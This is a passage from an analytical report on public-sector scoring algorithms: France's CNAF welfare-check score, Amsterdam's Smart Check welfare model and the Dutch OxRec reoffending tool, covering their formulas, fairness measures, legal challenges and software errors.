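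The maintenance input has a clear name, but it can mislead readers of the press pack, who would assume that receiving child maintenance raises the score. The multiplier is 1.9 whether a household declares that it receives maintenance or that it does not, compared with the 45% of households that made no declaration about it. The input therefore probably identifies households that have to declare their income every quarter, which is a plausible source of errors but has little to do with maintenance.

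The note also doesn't mention that the input for children's activity covers only children over 16, which La Quadrature found in the code. It doesn't specify whether income is per person or per household either. A claimant who wants to check a score therefore needs the code as well.

### Scoring one household

Suppose a single parent has a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old student at home. The parent earns 0.9 times the minimum wage and receives €500 a month in benefits, including €200 of in-work benefit.

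| Fact | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Single parent | 1 | 1 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Child is a student | 1.5 | – |
| €500 a month in benefits | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| €200 a month of in-work benefit | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Earns 0.9 times the minimum wage | 1.1 | 1 |
| Answered the maintenance question | 1.9 | – |
| **All multiplied together** | **13.4** | **7.6** |

The single parent's odds of a large overpayment are 13.4 times those of a reference household in the first model and 7.6 times in the second. CNAF's note does not give the constant needed to turn these ratios into probabilities, so suppose that a reference household has a 4% chance of a large overpayment in both models. Its odds are then 0.04 / 0.96, or 1 to 24. The single parent's odds are 13.4 / 24 = 0.56 in the first model (a probability of 36%) and 7.6 / 24 = 0.32 in the second (24%).

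CNAF averages the two scores, weighting each by the number of months its model covers. On 1 March 2026, the previous 24 months included 12 before the change and 12 after it, so the final score is (12 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.24) / 24 = 0.30.

If the student moved out and nothing else changed, the first model's multiplier would fall from 13.4 to 6.0 and its probability from 36% to 20%. In the same model, a working couple with no children at home, an income of more than twice the minimum wage and less than €200 a month in benefits has a multiplier of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The single parent's odds with the student still at home are about 33 times the couple's.

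### What the 2025 tests compared

Between April and July 2025, CNAF tested the 17-input model against the 2018 version. The minutes of its ethics committee, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), report that a higher share of the files the new model selected had large overpayments, and that the average overpayment was larger. The minutes give no figures for either result.

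Both versions are logistic regressions, so this comparison can't show what CNAF gave up by avoiding a more complex model. It also can't separate the effect of the new inputs from that of newer data. The old version was trained on payments made under rules that no longer applied, so almost any competent model trained on recent files might have performed better.

CNAF could train XGBoost on the same 12,000 files, with the same permitted inputs, to measure how much predictive performance it loses by using a readable model, as Räz did with the Swiss jobseekers. XGBoost's lead over logistic regression might be smaller in France, because it would have 12,000 files to train on rather than more than 160,000. CNAF's note doesn't report this comparison, or one with and without inputs such as address and past checks, which would show how much the rule on sensitive inputs reduces performance.

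CNAF plans to compare the score with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money. Random selection would find a large overpayment in about 18% of files, so the score has to do clearly better than that to justify its use. CNAF's April 2026 report on checks has no results for the new model yet. In the same report, CNAF warns that checks may recover less in 2026 and 2027 because pre-filled declarations prevent many errors. A fall in the amounts recovered would therefore not prove that the new model is worse.

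### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the use of the score. Ten more have since joined them, according to La Quadrature's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). CNAF published the code for the new version on 15 January 2026. By 30 January the claimants had reviewed its multipliers and filed a list of those they consider unlawful. They asked the court to ban the new version if it rejected their case against the old one.

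The claimants first argue that the score discriminates directly. A 2008 French law prohibits discrimination based on family situation and economic vulnerability, among other grounds, and many of the new inputs depend on a household's family situation or income. CNAF replies that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. The claimants accept that use but object to using the same facts to decide whom to check. CNAF also points out that the law allows such criteria when they serve a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. It considers economic inputs unavoidable because the benefits with the most errors depend on income.

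The claimants' second argument is about the people the score selects, whatever its inputs are. The model has no input for single parenthood, and nearly all single parents fall into the reference category for work situation. Yet they make up a large share of the highest scores, as a working group of the ethics committee discussed in *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025):

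| Files | Share from single parents |
|---|---|
| All households (implied by the other figures) | about 16% |
| Files with a large overpayment | 27% |
| Highest 5% of scores, 2018 version | 43% |
| Highest 5% of scores, new first model | 43% |
| Highest 5% of scores, new second model | 40% |
| Highest 1% of scores, 2018 version | 49% |

Large overpayments occur in 31% of single parents' files, compared with 18% of all files. Single parents account for 27% of large overpayments, so they would make up 27% of the files that a perfect score selected. The real score can't identify which families made an error, so it gives the highest ranks to the kinds of household where errors are most common. If a score in the highest 5% is right equally often for single parents and for everyone else, a single parent without a large overpayment is about five times as likely to be in that group as another claimant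 without one.

La Quadrature du Net reports that an internal CNAF study from October 2025 also found that single mothers, couples with at least one foreign partner, and households where one adult comes from outside the EU were over-represented. Gender and nationality are not inputs, so other inputs must act as proxies for them. In an earlier brief, La Quadrature argued that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination by sex, because most single parents are women. According to the claimants, CNAF told the court that its study was not reliable or significant enough to prove discrimination.

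The ethics committee noticed that the new model would select much the same groups as the old one. CNAF agreed, saying the structure of the benefits had not fundamentally changed since 2018. It maintains that the inputs reflect how error-prone each benefit is, not who receives it, and that the score selects households with no income less often than a random draw would. La Quadrature had predicted in an earlier article that a new version would change little, because the choice to look for overpayments determines who is selected. The single-parent figures support that prediction. Changing the label or the number of checks might therefore affect these families more than removing another input. The working group estimated that single parents would make up about half of those checked if CNAF checked the 1% of households with the highest scores, but 40% to 43% if it checked the top 5%.

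The claimants' third argument is that the score itself amounts to an automated decision, which EU privacy law restricts. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice took this view of a German credit score that lenders relied on heavily. The claimants cite a remark in the working group's minutes that inspectors check nearly all files in the top 1%. CNAF cites another figure from the same minutes, that 37% of files scoring at least 0.9 went unchecked for a year. That figure is weaker evidence of human judgement than it seems, because CNAF also requires 12 or 18 months between two checks of this kind, and inspectors plan their visits partly to save travel.

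France's Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman, sent the court an opinion in October 2025, before the new model launched. La Quadrature du Net reports that the opinion confirmed serious discrimination and found no legitimate aim that would justify the over-representation of protected groups. In January 2026, La Quadrature expected the written phase to end that month and a hearing to follow in the spring. It wanted the court to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

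### Does publishing the formula help people cheat?

CNAF once opposed releasing even its old code, arguing that fraudsters who knew the criteria "could organize and assemble fraudulent files". It handed over the older versions only after the national commission on access to administrative documents intervened. Its decision to publish the new formula suggests it now considers the risk acceptable, at least for this model.

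A person gains from changing an input if the change costs less than the fall in the chance of a check multiplied by what a check would cost them. Suppose a claimant who hides income would have to repay €2,000 after a check, and can lower the chance of one from 10% to 6% by changing an input. The change would save them €80 on average, so they will make it only if it costs less than that.

Cheats can't usefully manipulate many of the formula's inputs. Nobody can change a child's age, and a household that lowers its benefits to avoid suspicion loses the money it wanted. The old versions were easier to game because they used inputs that are easy to change, such as how often a person logged in. CNAF removed such inputs for ethical reasons, which also made the formula safer to publish.

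The sharp thresholds are a weaker point. In the second model, in-work benefit of €251 a month multiplies the odds by 2.6, and €249 multiplies them by 2.0. A claimant who could arrange to receive €2 less a month would lose €24 a year and lower their odds by 23%. Gradual effects would remove most of this incentive but make the table harder to read. The weights also stay fixed for several years, so people have time to learn where the thresholds are.

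The input for income corrections may be the easiest to exploit. It applies when a household lowers its pre-filled income in at least two declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and CNAF's specialist unit has not verified the corrections. A dishonest claimant can avoid triggering it by staying just below €150, while an honest one may leave a real mistake uncorrected for fear of a check and receive too little. CNAF told the ethics committee that corrections are rare and mostly wrong, but acknowledged that the pre-filled data are sometimes wrong, usually because information arrives late. Verifying more of the corrections would protect honest claimants while keeping the rule public.

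Publishing the formula helps fraudsters most when they invent a whole file, because they can then choose every input. In 2025 a court in Nice sentenced a man to four years in prison for collecting RSA through files he created with stolen identities. A forger who reads the table could invent a single person with no income who receives the standard amount of RSA, and the file would have a multiplier of only 1.8 in the second model. But the score was never designed to detect false identities. CNAF has a separate national unit for organised fraud, whose targeting led to 30% of the fraud cases detected in 2025. Publishing this formula does not reveal that unit's methods.

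Most of the people the score is meant to find could not game it, because they don't know they have made an error. The argument for secrecy therefore applies to a minority of cases, and neither CNAF nor its critics have published a measurement of how many people in that minority change their behaviour. This could be measured using CNAF's annual random checks. If more households corrected their income by just under €150 after January 2026 than in 2025, and inspectors found more false declarations among them, that would be good evidence of gaming.

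## Two Dutch systems with readable models that still went wrong

CNAF's new score is too recent for anyone to know how well it works. Two Dutch systems with readable models have longer records, and both are now out of use. The city of Amsterdam dropped its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2023 after a trial on real applicants. The Dutch probation service paused its reoffending score, OxRec, in February 2026, after inspectors found that its software had never calculated the score correctly.

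### What Amsterdam built

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen welfare applications and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit them at home. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening, and hoped for fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The newsroom asked for the code and documents in January 2023 and received them immediately. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals.

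Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so it had a readable curve for each of its 15 inputs. None of the inputs was gender, nationality or another characteristic protected by discrimination law. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, describes them as information about address, housing, earlier benefits, assets and income. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

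The city took its label, whether an application had been "investigation worthy", from past investigations. Staff made that judgement, and the city admitted that it was open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to doubt foreign applicants, the model would have learned to flag them more often, and those flags would have counted as correct in tests against the same label. More than half of the training files had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with.

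### The first test

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups.

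People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The caseworkers' screening had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people with another nationality slightly less often than people with only Dutch nationality.

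That last comparison also depends on the label. If investigators tended to find fault with foreign applicants who had done nothing wrong, those cases would count as correct flags, and the caseworkers would look fairer than they were. No fairness measure based on this label can detect that bias.

### One set of results, four measures of fairness

A *confusion matrix* counts a model's correct and incorrect decisions. The rates that Lighthouse Reports gives for the first version of Smart Check imply these counts for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

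| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

Each of the following measures uses the same counts:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 346 / 1,000 = 34.6% | 531 / 1,000 = 53.1% | Not Dutch |
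| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 137 / 1,000 = 13.7% | 177 / 1,000 = 17.7% | Not Dutch |
| False positive rate: share wrongly flagged among people not worth investigating | 137 / 530 = 25.8% | 177 / 403 = 43.9% | Not Dutch |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | 137 / 346 = 39.6% | 177 / 531 = 33.3% | Dutch |

Both groups could truthfully complain, because flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants, while foreign applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

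The measures conflict because the label is more common among non-Dutch applicants. It applies to 597 of every 1,000, compared with 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, which leaves 403 non-Dutch and 530 Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating. Suppose the city equalises its chosen measure by reducing the wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants to 137. Their false positive rate is then 137 / 403 = 34%, still well above the 26% for Dutch applicants. To equalise that rate, the city would have to reduce the wrong flags to 104, and Dutch applicants would then be worse off on its chosen measure. Both measures can be equal only if the model wrongly flags no one.

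Removing 40 wrong flags would widen the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. The easiest way to remove them is to drop the flagged non-Dutch applicants with the lowest scores. If half of the dropped flags were wrong, the city would drop 80 people and keep 451. Only 137 / 451 = 30% of the remaining flags would be wrong, so the gap with Dutch applicants would grow from 6 percentage points to 9.

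Lighthouse goes too far in stating that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The mathematics rules out equality on every measure at once, but it allows partial improvements. If the model flagged 209 non-Dutch applicants correctly and 137 wrongly, three of the four measures would be equal and the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 18 points to 8. But the model would find only 35% of the non-Dutch applications that are worth investigating, down from 59%.

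### Reweighting the training files

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting its training files. It gave more weight to applications labelled worth investigating if the applicant had a Western nationality, and less if the applicant had a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other applications.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 training files belong to Western applicants, and 270 of those (45%) have a positive label. The other 400 belong to non-Western applicants, and 230 of them (57.5%) have one. (These numbers are invented.) The city could make the rate 50% in both groups with these weights:

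| Files | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 300 / 270 = 1.11 | 300 / 330 = 0.91 |
| Non-Western | 200 / 230 = 0.87 | 200 / 170 = 1.18 |

In the reweighted files, nationality no longer helps predict the label, so the model gains less from inputs that act as proxies for nationality.

On the past applications, the correction made the share wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and that difference increased after the correction.

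### The 2023 pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on all new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. This ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse, or from April to July according to the city's register entry.

The model was now biased in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that were justified was almost the same as caseworkers had achieved. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was ending the project. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff.

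The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. Suppose half of the training files were worth investigating but only 7% of new applications are, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The odds that a typical application is worth investigating then fall from 1 to 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075, and the odds behind every score should shrink by the same factor. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27, which become 0.096, a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with a real probability above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged. The true share may be higher, but the mismatch would still be large. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

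The reversed bias is harder to explain. The weights may have offset a difference between nationalities that existed mainly in the files caseworkers had already picked out. If the difference was smaller among all applicants, the same weights would overcorrect. Nobody has established this, and Lighthouse did not trace the reversal to any of the 15 curves. France avoided the problem of preselected files by training its score on random checks.

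Outsiders would also have struggled to repeat the city's work exactly. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate the original split of the files into training and test sets, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report.

### A reoffending score in the courts

OxRec, short for Oxford Risk of Recidivism, estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within one or two years. The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024 when advising prosecutors, judges and prisons. Their advice can influence whether a suspect stays in custody, according to *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing note from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (the justice ministry).

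The Dutch version has 13 inputs, including age, sex, employment, income, drug misuse and a score for the person's neighbourhood. It is a Cox regression, like the Scottish model that predicts falls. The software classes the resulting probability as low, medium or high. For reoffending of any kind, medium starts at 30% and high at 50%.

In February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published its findings on the tool. The official report, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, identifies three faults in the probation service's software:

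- The service had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who were not in prison. This made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for the others.
- The software treated anyone who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained. Because of the swap, these people ended up with the right formula after all.
- The weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the formula for general reoffending. Drug misuse therefore multiplied the estimated rate of reoffending by 1.67 instead of 1.77.

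Repairing only the first fault is risky because, once the formulas are in the right places, the second fault gives people with short detentions the wrong one. The ministry has reported that the service repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and made some other changes, but its report does not specify whether these included the detention rule.

The service had also left out two of the original inputs. It dropped migration background to avoid discrimination, and gave everybody 30.75% of that input's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the training data had such a background. It had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the software scored everyone as if they had none, which made the score too low for people with psychosis. Removing an input properly means retraining the model, which the service never did, because the weights depend on one another, as they did in the pneumonia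 example.

### How often was the risk category wrong?

The press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) reports that about a quarter of recommendations had an incorrect risk assessment. The full report gives a lower figure on a different basis. The inspectors compared the probation service's software with the formula its developers had intended, using every possible combination of answers (more than 2.9 million) rather than real cases.

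| Category, compared with the intended formula | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The 21% for general reoffending would match the share of real recommendations only if every combination of answers were equally common. Every estimated percentage was at least slightly off, but many errors were too small to change the category. For general reoffending, underestimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points and overestimates by 6.2.

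The direction of the errors is uncertain too. In the simulation, 75% of estimates for general reoffending were too low. But three of the four possible answers about detention describe people held for at least six months, so these prisoners, whose scores the swap lowered, probably make up about three quarters of the combinations. The swap raised scores for suspects and convicted people who are not in prison, whom the probation service also scores. If they make up much more than a quarter of real cases, overestimates may have been more common than the simulation suggests.

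The benchmark also has limits. The intended formula includes migration background, which the service had good legal reasons to omit, so part of the measured error comes from that omission. A score that follows the formula correctly can still be inaccurate. Oxford researchers had trained the model on 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. When they tested it on 15,401 Dutch people, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and the model greatly overstated the risk. They lowered everybody's estimate by the same factor and kept the Swedish weights. The Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs also differed from the Swedish ones. For example, having a job meant paid work in Sweden, but the Dutch service also counted volunteering and caring for children.

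### Why nobody noticed for seven years

The Inspectorate used the program's version history to trace the three faults back to 2018, when the program was first used. For almost all of the time since then, the formula and its weights had been public in a 2019 scientific paper, and every recommendation gave the calculated percentage. A defence lawyer who knew a client's 13 answers could in principle have repeated the calculation and found that the result did not match.

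Even when a formula is published, someone has to check that the software follows it, and nobody had that job. Responsibility for the service's algorithms was spread over three organisations. They had too few software tests to catch such mistakes and no plan to check regularly whether predictions matched actual reoffending. Scoring one made-up prisoner by hand and then with the software could have revealed the swap.

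Probation officers would have found it hard to notice. Their screens showed the percentage and the category but not the weights, so they could not see which answers had raised a score. They often didn't find out whether a person had reoffended. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and suggested moving it towards the score when the percentage was within a point or two of the next category. The software asked for their final judgement immediately after showing the result. That judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, though we can't tell from the figures how many officers would have reached the same conclusion without OxRec.

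The service also uses three scoring systems for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Officers can see the whole-number points for each answer, and the inspectors found no faults in how the software calculated the individual scores. This is only weak evidence that visible points make mistakes easier to catch, because adding a few whole numbers is also much easier to program. However, two of the tools had no known validation on Dutch offenders, and the software did not calculate the combined score that their manuals require.

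### A warning that people could read

One problem came to light early, in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity, because many people with a migration background live in the same districts. Neither the probation service nor the minister responsible addressed the point about proxies in their replies. The probation service said that the Dutch version had no question about ethnicity, and the minister, Dekker (2020), told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by origin.

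The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use them only under strict conditions, such as showing that they substantially improve the model and that no reasonable alternative exists. The Inspectorate found that the service had not met these conditions. The service had defended the neighbourhood score by arguing that it changed the estimated probability by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. This weakened the case for keeping the score, because an input with such a small effect can hardly improve the predictions substantially.

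The inspectors did not measure whether OxRec treated people with a migration background worse. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, State secretary Van Bruggen (2026) told parliament that the service would investigate this and would remove an input only if it led to unjustified discrimination.

### Since the pause

The Inspectorate warned the probation service in July 2025, but the service kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At its usual rate, the service would have produced about 25,000 more scores in that time, some of them after the swap was fixed. The service had told the inspectors that stopping would seriously disrupt its work, and the ministry later said that the pause had needed careful preparation.

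The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, sets out the next steps. Probation officers continue to assess risk with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may review the result. The probation service has to check all of its software before OxRec returns. It has also ordered the privacy assessment that the law already required. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry, last changed four days after the pause, lists the tool as in development and mentions a new validation on Dutch data. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026, but no update appears to be public as of early December.

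Nobody knows how many people the errors harmed. Judges had cited OxRec in at least 97 published rulings, always for general reoffending, where the errors were larger. When a member of parliament asked whether anyone had wrongly received a harsher punishment because of the algorithm, Van Bruggen answered that no such cases were known. That offers little reassurance, because the ministry also explained in its letter that nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have advised with a different score.

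### Which causes the readable model helped to find

| Cause | Smart Check | OxRec |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Past judgements by staff, partly subjective | No fault reported |
| Sample | Files that staff had already chosen to investigate | Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009 |
| Threshold | 0.56, probably far too low for ordinary applications | No fault reported |
| Proxy | Inputs linked to nationality | Neighbourhood score and income |
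| Faulty code | No fault reported | Swapped formulas, wrong weight for drug misuse |
| Missing checks | No comparison with caseworkers during the pilot | Too few software tests, no regular validation |

Readable inputs helped most in exposing the problem with OxRec's proxies. Van Dijck needed only the list of inputs to object to them, six years before the pause. The list also shows that severe mental illness is not an input. The published weights helped expose the error in the code, because an inspector could compare 0.512 with 0.571.

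Readability did little to reveal the other causes. People found the problems with labels and samples by asking where the data came from. Amsterdam discovered its model's bias by counting wrong flags in each group, using nationality data that the model never received. It could have done the same count for a neural network. Similarly, the pilot's results exposed the low threshold.

Supporters of readable models can fairly reply that a black box would have hidden more. They are clearly right about a secret model like COMPAS, because van Dijck could not have criticised an input he did not know about, and inspectors without the intended formula would have had nothing to compare the software with. The reply is weaker for a complex model that its developers have published. Even if nobody understood the weights, inspectors could detect a swap by running the official copy and the service's version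 on the same cases and comparing the results, though they would have more trouble finding the cause.

Readability can also reassure people too easily. In the same report, the Inspectorate concluded that the probation service was transparent about its algorithms and that OxRec had never worked as intended. Amsterdam's model failed too, but the city compared its flags with investigators' findings and stopped using it within months. The probation service made no such comparison, and its errors lasted more than seven years.
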